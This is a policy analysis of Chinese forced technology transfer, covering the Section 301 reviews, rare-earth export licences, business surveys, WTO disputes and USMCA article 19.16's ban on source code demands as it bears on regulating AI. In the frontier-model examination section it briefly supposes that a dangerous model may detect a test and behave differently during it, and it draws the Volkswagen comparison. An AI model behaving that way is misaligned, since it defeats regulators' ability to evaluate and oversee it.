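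The review also covered medical device procurement. In 2021 China's finance ministry and MIIT circulated guidelines, known as Document 551, that set minimum local content for several hundred products bought by public bodies, many of them medical devices. A foreign manufacturer could meet such a requirement by building its own factory in China, without giving its technology to anyone. The pressure to transfer technology is greater if the technology itself has to count as Chinese. According to USTR's fact sheet on the Phase One agreement, American companies had transferred technology to joint venture partners so that it would qualify as "local".

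Procurement differs from licensing because a company shut out of public procurement may still sell to other customers. This helps less in medical devices, where public hospitals are such a large part of the market. The local content rules are good evidence that China still favoured companies that moved production there, but weaker evidence of forced transfer, unless a manufacturer also had to share its designs.

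USTR proposed higher tariffs on goods including electric vehicles, semiconductors, syringes and medical gloves. It said it had chosen many of these sectors because China wanted to dominate them or because the United States had recently invested in them. The increases are therefore not evidence of where companies had reported the most pressure.

A second four-year review began in May 2026, according to Orbitax's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of China's Acts, Policies, and Practices*. In October USTR continued the tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American businesses asked it to, Law360 reported in *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. Steptoe's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs* explains that such a request obliges USTR to carry out a full review and decide whether forced transfer persists.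 The continuation itself was not a new finding on that question.

### The investigation of Phase One compliance

USTR opened a separate Section 301 investigation on 24 October 2025 into whether China had fully implemented the Phase One agreement, how any failure to do so burdened American commerce, and what to do in response (USTR, 2025). It held a public hearing in Washington on 16 December.

Chapter 7 of the agreement sets out a procedure for disputes. The two governments consult at increasingly senior levels, with no independent panel to decide who is right. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) that USTR's notice did not mention this procedure. Under Section 301, the United States alone judges whether China kept its promises, much as it did in 2018.

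The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the investigation would continue and could lead to tariffs. China's commerce ministry replied in February 2026 that China had upheld the spirit of the agreement (*The spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions*, 2026). Steptoe still described the investigation as ongoing that spring.

ITIF told USTR that China had not fully met any of its main Phase One commitments. Its strongest figures concern purchases, which anyone can check against trade statistics. China had promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, but it reached only 58 percent of the overall target.

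ITIF's evidence on technology transfer was much older. It cited the dispute over the Chevrolet Volt, nine years before the agreement, and its own 2022 testimony about the cloud restrictions on Amazon and Microsoft. Those restrictions remained after the agreement, but China began relaxing them in 2024. For its claim that forced transfer remained common, ITIF relied mainly on USTR's own 2024 review, so this part of the submission gives USTR little independent confirmation.

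USTR could therefore find that China broke the agreement based on the missing purchases alone. Such a finding would not show how Chinese regulators treat trade secrets.

### Licences for rare earths

The most prominent recent complaints concern exports from China. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, loudspeakers, medical scanners and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets.

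In earlier cases, a foreign company that refused to disclose its secrets lost the chance to enter or expand in the Chinese market, but it could keep selling elsewhere. A manufacturer that cannot get magnets may have to stop production at home, even if it sells nothing in China. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of magnets.

The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but it needs documents from the foreign customer about who will use the magnets and for what. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was asking for production details and confidential customer lists. The Italian loudspeaker maker B&C Speakers said it had supplied pictures of its production line and the names of some customers. CLEPA, which represents European car parts makers, said its members had submitted hundreds of applications since early April and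 that the authorities seemed to have approved only about a quarter. It also said that procedures varied between provinces and that in several cases officials had asked for information that was sensitive for intellectual property reasons.

These complaints are better evidence of what authorities requested than most of those USTR collected in 2018, because a company and an industry association spoke publicly and the applications were in writing. The companies also had less to lose by complaining than a company seeking approval for a factory in China, although they still needed the next licence.

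The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the ministry had asked China's own rare-earth companies for lists of employees with technical expertise, because the government wanted to stop these specialists from taking know-how abroad. The requests show how highly China valued its rare-earth technology, but they are not an example of extracting secrets from foreign companies.

The commerce ministry said that the licensing system followed international practice, was not aimed at any particular country, and would approve applications for civilian use that met the rules. In June it also offered a faster "green channel" for qualifying European applications. Other governments also control exports that could have military uses, and the United States asks exporters about the final user. Officials need to know where magnets are going to keep them out of missiles. A picture of a loudspeaker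 factory is reasonable evidence, but a full customer list is harder to justify when the application covers a single order.

None of these reports shows that officials gave the information to a Chinese competitor. The exporter may be a more immediate risk, because it may handle the buyer's documents. A magnet maker could learn from them which products the buyer was planning and how badly it needed the parts. The buyer's customer list would be especially useful to a magnet maker that also wanted to sell finished motors.

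The 2019 laws cover this situation poorly. The Foreign Investment Law protects foreign investors and the companies they own in China, and a German manufacturer that only buys magnets may be neither. The Administrative Licensing Law gives the applicant, usually the Chinese exporter, the right to object. The Phase One agreement's rule against unnecessary disclosure refers to "foreign persons", so its wording could cover a European company, but only the United States could enforce it. China's Export Control Law requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but this does not help a customer that has already had to show its secrets to its supplier.

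On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, some of which would have applied to products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements. The White House said China would also issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments to the same customer. China's commerce ministry confirmed in December that it had approved some. A customer with a general licence should have to disclose less often, although the first application may still require as much detail.

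Negotiators agreed in September 2026 to extend the trade truce temporarily, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*. But on 6 November, Newsroom America reported, Greer and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to implement the Busan arrangement fully and at once. Their complaint suggests that Washington did not consider the promises of 2025 fulfilled. It does not show that the ministry was still asking customers for trade secrets, because the arrangement covers far more than rare earths.

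### Why few cases test the ban

A company that thinks an official has broken the ban can complain to a higher authority or sue. Either step would reveal the company's identity, and it will probably need the government's approval again. It often does better to negotiate over what it discloses, in which case nobody outside learns of the official's request.

The court record is also incomplete. China does not publish all its intellectual property cases, and ITIF thinks this is meant to hinder independent monitoring. Outsiders who find no judgment against an official under Article 22 therefore cannot tell whether no company sued, companies settled, or a court decided a case and did not publish it.

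The new laws may also have changed how officials ask for technology. An official who once put a demand in writing now has a reason to make it by telephone, which would make the ban look more effective than it is. But a company's lawyer can also now cite the law in a meeting. If the official then accepts a shorter document, the ban has worked, but there is no record of that success.

American complaints have become broader. In October 2026 a senior US trade official accused Beijing of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). China could still face that accusation even if it stopped every improper request for trade secrets.

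## How common forced transfer was, and who disputes it

Both governments have cited surveys by business associations, because individual complaints cannot show how many foreign companies faced demands for technology. In the US-China Business Council's *2017 Member Survey*, 19 percent of companies said they had been directly asked to transfer technology to China in the past three years. The council told USTR that its earlier surveys had produced similar results. In one of them, according to China-US Focus, a little over 20 percent of 100 companies reported such requests.

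Among the companies that had received a request, 67 percent said it came from another company, usually a Chinese partner, during negotiations, while 33 percent named the central government and 25 percent named a local government. Companies could name more than one source. Since 19 percent of all respondents had received a request, about 6 percent had received one from the central government and about 5 percent from a local government. The share that had received one from any level of government was therefore between about 6 and 11 percent, depending on how many companies had heard from both.

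These percentages probably represent very few companies. The council had about 200 members and did not say how many replied, but shares of 67, 33 and 25 percent would fit 12 or 24 replies. If so, only four or eight companies reported a request from the central government, and one more or one fewer would have changed the result noticeably.

The government may also have been behind some of the requests that companies made. The council thought this happened in "many cases", although it had told USTR that September that it happened in "some cases". It published no figure for either. The 6 percent is therefore a minimum for central government involvement, and the survey does not show how much higher the true share was.

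Licensing problems were far more common than requests for technology. In the same survey, 65 percent of companies reported difficulties with licences and approvals. Even if every company that was asked for technology also had these difficulties, about 70 percent of the companies with difficulties had received no direct request. Most of them were presumably dealing with delays, unclear rules and paperwork.

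### The American and European chambers

In a 2013 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 35 percent of companies were concerned about technology transfer as a condition of market access. This is almost twice the US-China Business Council's figure, but it measures concern and may include companies that had never been asked to transfer technology.

In a 2019 member survey by the European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, 20 percent of respondents said they had felt compelled to transfer technology in exchange for market access. Nearly two-thirds of these cases had occurred in the previous two years, and a quarter were still going on. According to Portfolio Adviser, the question covered companies that unwillingly gave up technology in a joint venture agreement or to comply with a regulation. It therefore included regulatory review, but the total does not separate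 out those cases.

The 2019 figure was double the 10 percent of 2017, but nearly all of the increase had come by 2018, when 532 companies replied and the chamber recorded 19 percent. DW nevertheless reported that the problem had worsened over the past year. Chinese officials may have become more demanding between 2017 and 2018. Washington was also investigating the practice then, and the publicity could have made companies more willing to report it or to describe an old bargain as forced. The chamber had no wish to help the case for tariffs, which its vice president, Charlotte Roule, said it opposed.

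The share of European medical device makers that felt compelled to transfer technology rose from 19 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2020. These companies depend heavily on public hospitals, so the increase fits the complaints about procurement. However, the figures for this one industry are based on far fewer answers than those for the whole membership, and they provide little evidence about China's ban on forced transfer, which took effect only in January 2020.

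### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Technology transfer is less prominent in the newest American surveys. For its *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026), AmCham China, as the American Chamber now calls itself, surveyed more than 360 companies in October and November 2025. It asked how much eight possible changes in Chinese policy would encourage them to invest. Two of these were a reduced need to transfer technology and more control over their Chinese operations. Companies attached the most importance to a more transparent and predictable regulatory environment, stronger protection of intellectual property, and fewer industrial policies that create barriers. Over 60 percent also said that foreign and Chinese companies in their industry were treated equally.

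A company might rank technology transfer lower on this list because officials no longer ask for it, because it has already transferred what they wanted, or because it has learned to keep its best technology outside China. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ban worked, though it does suggest that most companies now have bigger worries.

The US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) had 175 responses. Sixteen percent of companies said the protection of intellectual property had improved over the past year, 10 percent said it had worsened and 58 percent saw no change. They were much more negative about public procurement, where 4 percent saw improvement and 22 percent saw worsening. Of the 79 companies that described their procurement difficulties, 44 percent cited unpublished directives or secret documents with instructions to choose Chinese products, up 14 percentage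 points from 2025. The share citing excessive security assessments of bidders fell 15 points, to 18 percent.

A buyer told to avoid foreign products has no reason to ask a foreign supplier for technology in return for a contract. If such instructions are becoming the more common form of pressure, fewer companies will report forced transfers even though their market position has worsened.

Many American companies also develop technology in China by choice. Of 87 companies asked why they did research there, 52 percent cited the scale and sophistication of local demand, and 46 percent cited the innovation ecosystem. In the technology sector, 78 percent said their Chinese research contributed to products they sold worldwide. Know-how now moves in both directions inside these companies, and a Chinese engineer who later joins a competitor may take more of it than an official could learn from a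 company's application.

### Why the true number is uncertain

Fear of retaliation probably makes the survey figures too low. Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks companies are justified in keeping quiet, but wrote in *China's Forced Technology Transfer Problem* (2018) that this silence had "served China's interests for decades". An anonymous questionnaire reduces the fear but does not remove it, since an employee in Shanghai may doubt that the answers will stay anonymous. Naomi Wilson, a policy director who followed the issue for American companies, told Marketplace that it was hard to say how common forced transfer was (*Forced tech transfers happen. But how do they actually work?*, 2019).

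The surveys also miss companies that left China or never went. In the 2017 survey, about 80 percent of respondents had been in the country for more than ten years and only 3 percent for less than five. Companies that had refused a demand and left were not included, and few respondents were negotiating their first entry, when officials have the most influence. Around a third or more of respondents said that worries about intellectual property limited the research they did in China, or the products they made, licensed or sold there, which left less technology for anyone to demand.

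Other biases make the figures too high. A company with a grievance has more reason to answer a survey than one without, and associations use the results to lobby both governments. The questions were also broad. If a Chinese manufacturer asked a foreign supplier to include a licence in the price, which would be unremarkable in any country, the 2017 survey counted that request together with a demand from a ministry.

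Being asked for technology, feeling compelled to provide it and actually transferring it are different things. A company can refuse a request without consequences. It can also feel compelled when nobody has asked, for example because a published rule obliges it to form a joint venture. The US-China Business Council offered companies that had been asked four ways to describe what happened next:

- they found the request acceptable and transferred the technology;
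- they found it unacceptable but had to comply to do business;
- they softened the request but still had to transfer some technology;
- they withdrew from the deal.

At least half of these companies transferred something, but that includes companies content with the terms. Only the second and third answers describe a forced transfer that took place. The council said some companies had limited the damage by keeping control of the technology or negotiating an acceptable licence fee.

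Based on the surveys, perhaps one in five foreign companies received a request or felt pressure to transfer technology around 2017 to 2019, and a much smaller share reported a direct demand from an authority. That is still a large number of companies in a market of China's size, and the share was higher in industries where the government controlled entry or was the main customer. But none of the surveys counted companies whose secrets had reached a competitor through a licence application or expert panel.

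### The Chinese government's defence

The Chinese government (2018) answered the American charges in a white paper that September, writing that it had "never introduced policies or practices" that forced foreign companies to transfer technology. It said foreign companies had come to China voluntarily to reach a growing market, lower their production costs and earn money from their technology for longer. It argued that calling such deals forced only because Chinese companies later became more advanced went against "the spirit of contract".

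The white paper used product life cycle theory to explain why companies would transfer technology willingly. A product is most profitable when it is new. As newer technologies replace it, a multinational can move the older technology to a developing country, where it keeps earning money and helps pay for research on the next product. In this account, China received mostly standardised or obsolete technology, and both seller and buyer gained from the transfer.

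According to the white paper, foreign companies received payment for their technology in three ways. They could sell it outright for an agreed price or a discounted share in a business, include its cost in the price of equipment and components, or charge licence fees. For example, a Chinese company that buys a complex machine may need the supplier's services and spare parts for years. It may prefer to pay once for the technology behind them, in which case its request for a transfer is part of an ordinary negotiation over price.

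The government also cited China's own spending on research and development, which reached 1.76 trillion yuan in 2017, or 2.13 percent of economic output, after growing by nearly 20 percent a year since 2000. The white paper quoted Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, who credited China's progress to its entrepreneurs, schools and investment in basic science, and not to "taking a stake in some US company". It defended joint venture requirements as lawful and common in other countries.

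The life cycle argument is plausible for many older products, and it explains why so many transfers caused no complaint. It is less convincing for electric cars in 2011 or cloud computing in 2016, when the technology was new and companies tried to keep it. Payment also doesn't prove that a transfer was voluntary. If a company must accept a Chinese partner to enter the market, it may sign even if the partner offers less than the technology would fetch elsewhere. Neither the white paper nor the Chinese associations' testimony in 2017 explained why reviewers asked for trade secrets. Licensing does not explain these requests, because applicants sign no licence contract with reviewers.

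China also used the American Chamber's surveys in its defence. The 2018 white paper said that intellectual property infringement had fallen from seventh among members' concerns in 2011 to twelfth in 2018. A second white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations* (2019), put the starting rank at fifth. Both papers cited concern about infringement, which does not include cases where a company legally signs away its technology under pressure. The 2019 paper called the accusation of forced transfer "baseless and untenable", three months after China's legislature banned the practice.

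### Economists on payment and pressure

The white paper took its most useful figures from Nicholas Lardy, an American economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. Lardy pointed out in April 2018 that China's payments for foreign technology had risen about fourfold in a decade, to $28.6 billion in 2017, the fourth-highest total in the world. A country that obtained most of its technology through pressure or theft would have little reason to pay so much for it.

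Branstetter, who is also affiliated with the Peterson Institute, accepted the figures but disputed the conclusion. China had become the world's largest manufacturer and exporter, and many of its exports went to countries where customs officers can seize goods that infringe a patent. Chinese exporters therefore had to pay for licences regardless of what happened inside China. A large total also doesn't show whether each seller received a fair price.

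The two arguments are compatible, since most Chinese companies may pay normally for technology while some use the government's power to get it cheaply. Economists could learn more by comparing what Chinese and other buyers paid for the same technology. If companies that needed an approval or a local partner regularly accepted less from Chinese buyers, that would be good evidence of pressure. But companies keep these prices confidential and rarely sell the same technology on identical terms.

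Daniel Gros, a European economist, rejected the charge more broadly. In Project Syndicate's *The Myth of China's Forced Technology Transfer*, he argued that the effects on foreign companies and on China's economy were "vastly overestimated", as was the amount of force involved. These are separate claims, since a transfer can be forced or voluntary regardless of how much it helps a competitor or the Chinese economy. The small share of companies that reported government requests supports Gros on how often force was used, but it does not measure the value of what those companies gave up.

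Branstetter attributed the pressure to market power. When many Chinese buyers act together under the government's direction, a foreign seller faces something like a single customer and has to accept its terms. He compared this to a cartel, and thought that a licence obtained for a small fraction of its value came close to theft. His example was General Electric, which wanted to sell turbines for China's new power plants in the early 2000s. State-owned companies dominated the power industry, and the Communist Party in effect appointed their top executives. An executive could insist that General Electric share its technology with Chinese suppliers, even if this meant paying more for less reliable turbines, because the Party wanted a domestic turbine industry. If General Electric refused, a rival such as Siemens might accept.

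This account helps to explain the 2017 survey, in which companies made twice as many of the requests as the central government did. A request from a state-owned buyer may be government policy even when no official takes part. But the council did not publish how many of those companies were state-owned. In the turbine case, too, the demand came from a customer rather than a regulator. Branstetter did write that regulators could quietly press foreign companies for technology in return for approvals, but he cited an article by two other economists for this and gave no new cases.

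Branstetter also warned that earlier estimates of American losses, which ranged from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly reflected stolen or infringed intellectual property. Those estimates cannot show the cost of forced transfer, let alone of transfer through regulatory review.

Although Branstetter supported the charge, he opposed Trump's tariffs, which he expected to hurt American companies and workers more than the Chinese companies that benefited from the transfers. He wanted sanctions against those Chinese companies, imposed together with European and Asian allies so that China could not turn to their firms instead. To identify the companies to sanction, he proposed that the US government require American multinationals to report forced transfers. This could have produced much better data than a voluntary survey, and a company could have told Chinese officials that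 it had to report. But companies would have had to trust the US government to keep their reports secret.

### What joint ventures passed on

Researchers can study joint ventures more closely than regulatory files because official records show who owned the ventures and how the partners later performed. In *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (2018), Kun Jiang, Wolfgang Keller and colleagues used Chinese administrative data from 1998 onwards on roughly a quarter of the world's international joint ventures. They found that technology reached the Chinese parent company as well as the venture, and that other Chinese companies in the same industry gained perhaps twice as much from joint ventures as from wholly foreign-owned investment.

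Foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies than other companies, so some of these partners would have improved anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this, but no statistical method removes the problem entirely.

Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues (2020) examined the car industry in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, using detailed ratings of the engines, seats, transmissions and other features of cars sold in China. If a joint venture's cars had especially good engines, the Chinese partner's own brand tended to be relatively strong in engines too. Comparing the features of a single car avoids much of the problem with partner selection, since a better-managed company should improve in all of them. They traced the learning to workers who changed jobs and to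 shared parts suppliers. But most of the improvement in Chinese cars had other causes, so the industry could probably have made much of its progress without the ownership rule.

Sabrina Howell's *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018) is less favourable to the policy. It examines how Chinese car makers responded when the government tightened fuel economy standards, which they could meet by improving their technology or by making smaller, less powerful cars. Chinese companies generally made smaller, less powerful cars, and those with joint ventures reduced the quality and price of their own models more than those without. One likely reason is that a company earning good profits from its foreign partner's cars has less incentive to develop competitive models itself.

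Howell's result is consistent with the finding on car quality, because a company can learn from its partner and still decide not to invest in what it has learned. Together the studies suggest that joint ventures passed on knowledge, but that its value depended on how the recipients used it.

None of this research measured regulatory review. A Chinese car maker can improve by using knowledge that workers and suppliers bring with them, even if no reviewer leaks a file.

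### The WTO disputes

Three WTO disputes arose from the complaints of 2018, and none produced a ruling on whether China forced companies to transfer technology.

The United States brought the first, known as DS542, against China's rules for technology licensing contracts. China removed the most onerous provisions in March 2019, shortly after a panel was formed, as China IPR's *The TIER Is Revised* (2019) described. That June, the panel told WTO members that the United States had asked it to suspend its work until the end of the year and that China had agreed. A WTO panel loses its authority after 12 months of suspension, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) confirmed that this one had lapsed. The United States got much of what it wanted from the case, but the panel never decided whether the old rules had broken WTO law.

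The European Union's case, DS549, dealt more directly with regulatory review. In December 2018 the EU widened its complaint to cover China's joint venture rules and its access rules for electric cars. It relied on section 7.3 of China's accession protocol, in which China had promised not to make investment approvals depend on technology transfer (claim reproduced in *New EU Consultations Request on (Alleged) Chinese Forced Technology Transfer*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2018). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said the rules "force or induce" European companies to give technology to their joint ventures in exchange for administrative approvals.

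A ruling would have clarified the scope of that promise, especially whether a government breaks it by inducing a transfer without ordering one. But the case did not get beyond consultations, the talks required before a panel hears a dispute. China then replaced its joint venture law with the Foreign Investment Law and opened car making to full foreign ownership, removing much of what the EU had challenged.

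Even a successful WTO case would have dealt mainly with published rules. Branstetter thought WTO litigation was badly suited to forced technology transfer because China imposed its demands outside the law and companies would not complain in public.

China brought the third case, DS543, against the American tariffs. The United States did not deny that the tariffs were inconsistent with its ordinary WTO obligations. According to Allen & Overy's *WTO panel issues ruling on U.S. tariffs against China* (2020), the United States argued that they were necessary to protect public morals, an exception in WTO law, because China had engaged in "state-sanctioned theft and misappropriation" of American technology. The panel accepted that norms against theft could count as public morals. But in September 2020 it found that the United States had not shown a sufficient connection between the tariffs and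 the protection of public morals.

Both governments said the decision supported them. China's Ministry of Commerce welcomed the panel's "objective findings", while USTR stressed that the panel had not disputed its evidence of Chinese misconduct. This is true but does little to help USTR's case, because the panel could decide against the tariffs without judging whether the evidence was right. The United States appealed in October 2020 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear a case, so the ruling never became binding.

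## Western laws against foreign demands for source code

The WTO cases over China's practices ended without a ruling on forced technology transfer. Meanwhile, the United States was writing bans on source code demands into its trade agreements. China has signed none of these agreements, so the bans do not protect companies from Chinese regulators, but they affect how the United States and its partners can regulate AI.

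### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement that the United States negotiated with eleven other Pacific Rim countries. In May 2015, two weeks after China suspended its source code rules for banks, Deputy US Trade Representative Robert Holleyman described twelve digital rules that Washington wanted in the agreement. One would bar members from requiring companies to hand over their technology, production processes or other proprietary information (Holleyman, 2015, *Remarks by Deputy U.S. Trade Representative Robert Holleyman*).

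Holleyman named no country when he set out this rule. Earlier in the speech he had quoted Senator Ron Wyden, who accused "repressive regimes in Russia, China, and elsewhere" of building walls around the internet, but Wyden's remark was about limits on the flow of data. Given the timing, the negotiators very probably had Chinese practices in mind. However, *Cybersecurity Provisions in Trade Agreements* (2019) notes that neither China nor Russia was ever part of the TPP, so the rule could not have stopped the Chinese bank guidelines.

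The final text of the source code clause, article 14.17, barred a member from demanding source code owned by a company from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software (IP-Watch, 2015). The ban covered only "mass-market software" and excluded software used for critical infrastructure. Covington (2015) noted that the agreement defined neither term. The clause also let governments order changes to source code to make a program comply with the law, and let companies agree in commercial contracts to provide their code.

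The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cybersecurity and the TPP* predicted that the missing definitions would cause endless disputes, because nearly all mass-market software runs on some computer involved in critical infrastructure. A government could have argued that the exclusion covered an ordinary office program because a power company used it. The post also observed that American software companies wanted the ban "right now", while they made most of the world's mass-market software. A country that imports more software than it exports has more reason to want to see the code.

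President Obama signed the TPP in 2016 and President Trump withdrew from it after taking office. The other members kept most of it under a new name, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership.

### Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The Trump administration then negotiated a stricter clause with Canada and Mexico in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), which took effect in July 2020. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* reproduces the agreement's chapter on digital trade.

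The ban in the first paragraph of article 19.16 resembles the TPP clause but is not limited to mass-market software and has no exclusion for critical infrastructure. It also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. Without this addition, a regulator that could not ask for a lender's program might have asked the lender to write down, step by step, how the program scores applicants.

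Under the exception in the second paragraph, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The exception mentions disclosure to the regulatory body but not to outside experts. An authority that wanted to share the code with an expert panel, as Chinese authorities did with safety and environmental files, would have to argue that the panel was working as part of the regulator.

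The article protects only software owned by a person or company from another member country, so it does not stop Canada from demanding a Canadian company's code. The digital chapter also excludes government procurement, so a ministry can still ask to see the code of a program it is considering buying. The same wording might therefore have allowed China's certification scheme for security products after Beijing limited it to government purchases in 2009.

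### Examining every frontier model before release

Suppose Canada passed a law under which nobody could offer a frontier model to Canadians until a regulator had examined it, and an American developer wanted to release one there. How far article 19.16 stood in the way would depend on what the regulator asked for:

- Test questions would be allowed. The regulator would see the model's answers and would need no source code.
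- The programs used to train and run the model are source code, so the ban would apply unless the exception did.
- A written account of the training method could count as an algorithm if it described the steps in the developer's code closely enough.
- The model weights are uncertain. No programmer wrote them as source code, but a developer could argue that they are an essential part of the software.

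If the regulator demanded the training code, Canada would have to rely on the exception, and the argument would depend on the meaning of "specific". The developer would say that a specific examination concerns a particular company or product that the regulator has singled out for a reason. A law that requires developers to submit every frontier model to the regulator does not single any out, and it makes access to the code a general condition of sale, which the first paragraph forbids. If the exception covered such a law, a government could avoid the ban by calling its demand an examination.

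Canada would answer that each examination is specific, because the regulator examines one named model from one developer before one release. The exception does not require a complaint or a suspicion of wrongdoing. It also lists inspections and examinations separately from investigations, and authorities often inspect routinely, as food inspectors do when they visit kitchens without a report of poisoning.

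Both readings are reasonable, though the developer's would give the ban more effect. The American government would have to bring the dispute, and no panel has settled the question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide for trade compliance staff, found no completed panel report on any part of the digital chapter.

Canada could reduce the risk by examining models in two stages. It could test every model using only questions, and open a separate file on a model only if its answers were worrying, for example if it gave workable help with a cyberattack. A demand for code in that file would fit the exception much better. But a dangerous model may pass the first stage, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test, and the regulator would then have no specific reason to look further.

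Canada could also claim that it needed the examination for its national security. The Business Software Alliance (BSA)'s *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025) describe the agreement's security exception as "self-judging", which means that each government decides what its security requires. BSA made this point to defend American restrictions on data transfers, but Canada could use the same exception against an American developer. The exception would suit an examination of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a labour regulator checking a hiring program for bias could hardly use it.

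### Coerced disclosure or regulatory oversight

BSA, which represents software companies, asked USTR to keep article 19.16 as it is. It listed the article's ban under the heading "No Forced Technology Transfer" and said the ban covered source code, algorithms "or other trade secrets", which is broader than the article's wording. Companies had also complained of forced technology transfer in China, but BSA gave no example of a Canadian or Mexican regulator demanding code.

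One reason to bind friendly governments is that other countries copy the rules. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, told USTR that limits on forced source code disclosure had since spread to agreements that third countries negotiated among themselves. A company can then cite a widely accepted standard when a government outside these agreements asks for its code. The standard would also have little credibility if the United States' closest partners did not follow it.

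Several business associations also made a security argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), saying that forced disclosure of source code could "enable malicious cyberactivity". The links between Chinese code reviewers and the Ministry of State Security make this a serious concern about China. The argument is weaker against a Canadian consumer agency, although a careless agency could also leak the code.

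Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wants the article removed. It argues in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) that the article lets regulators act only after someone has documented harm, and that they may be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The group compares this to letting drug companies sell medicines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. It also notes that the USMCA dropped the TPP's explicit permission to order changes to source code. A regulator that found a biased formula might therefore be less sure of its power to order a correction, though article 19.16 does not forbid one.

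One of Public Citizen's examples was Volkswagen, which sold millions of cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A regulator that had read the code before approving the cars might have caught this, if it had known where to look among a modern car's many programs. But researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust gases on the road. The case is good evidence that a product can detect a test and behave better during it, and that a more realistic test can reveal this without the source code.

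In Policy Options (2026), Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, made the narrower proposal that Canada ask for an exception letting labour and consumer regulators audit defined types of algorithmic system on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a complaint. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, wants a "right to audit" in the agreement because article 19.16 limits independent audits of AI. Jayapal (2025) and other members of the US Congress objected that the article also undermines right-to-repair laws, since an independent mechanic may need access to the software in a tractor or a wheelchair.

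Under the article, Canadian labour regulators can't demand an American supplier's code as a condition of sale, but they can test software that sets wages and schedules by feeding it invented employees and comparing the results, or ask the Canadian employer for its records. Critics sometimes overstate how much the article forbids, as Rahimian Bajgiran did in writing that these regulators cannot meaningfully audit such software. In *The Code Canada Has Not Written*, Appleton recommends a system built largely on these audit methods, with confidential inspection, testing in a closed environment and rules based on what an algorithm does. He also wants every measure to include an explicit security justification, presumably so that Canada can defend it under the agreement.

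The two sides disagree partly because they have different governments in mind. Industry is thinking of an authority that might pass on or exploit the code, while its critics are thinking of one that wants to protect workers and consumers. Article 19.16 does not distinguish between them. Its safeguards requirement comes closest, because an authority that cannot keep code confidential may not rely on the exception.

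### The American reversal of 2023

The US government came to see the ban as a limit on regulation. In WTO talks on electronic commerce in 2019, the Trump administration proposed a rule against national reviews of source code. On 25 October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew support for that proposal and two others on data. USTR (2023) said that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering how trade rules affected data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold".

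Wyden, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, called the decision "a win for China, plain and simple" (Lawder, 2023, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*). He said it would strengthen the Chinese model of censorship and surveillance and give up American leverage. This is one of the clearest statements linking the digital trade rules to China, but it was about the whole package, not source code in particular. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the withdrawal because she thought technology companies were using trade deals to prevent regulation. The Chamber of Commerce asked USTR to reverse the decision.

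China was taking part in these talks but had not been part of the TPP or USMCA negotiations, so the WTO proposal was a rare chance to put a general ban on source code demands to China directly. The ban would have bound China only if China had accepted it. *US drops proposals on data flows, source code, computing facilities* (Kanth, 2023) reports that Chinese officials at the meeting asked the Americans why they had dropped the proposals and got no answer.

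The reversal did not change any existing obligation. Article 19.16 still bound the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the United States also had a digital trade agreement with Japan. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* noted that USTR had negotiated the same objectives in that agreement, including protecting American source code from foreign governments. But the withdrawal made it harder for American officials to present the ban as a settled principle, because a foreign government that wanted to inspect code could now quote USTR's own statement about policy space.

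A group of business associations complained in NFTC's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024) that USTR had also removed at least 80 digital measures from the 2024 edition of its annual report on foreign trade barriers, including some that forced companies to disclose source code or algorithms. The number of countries whose data localisation rules the report analysed fell from 24 to seven.

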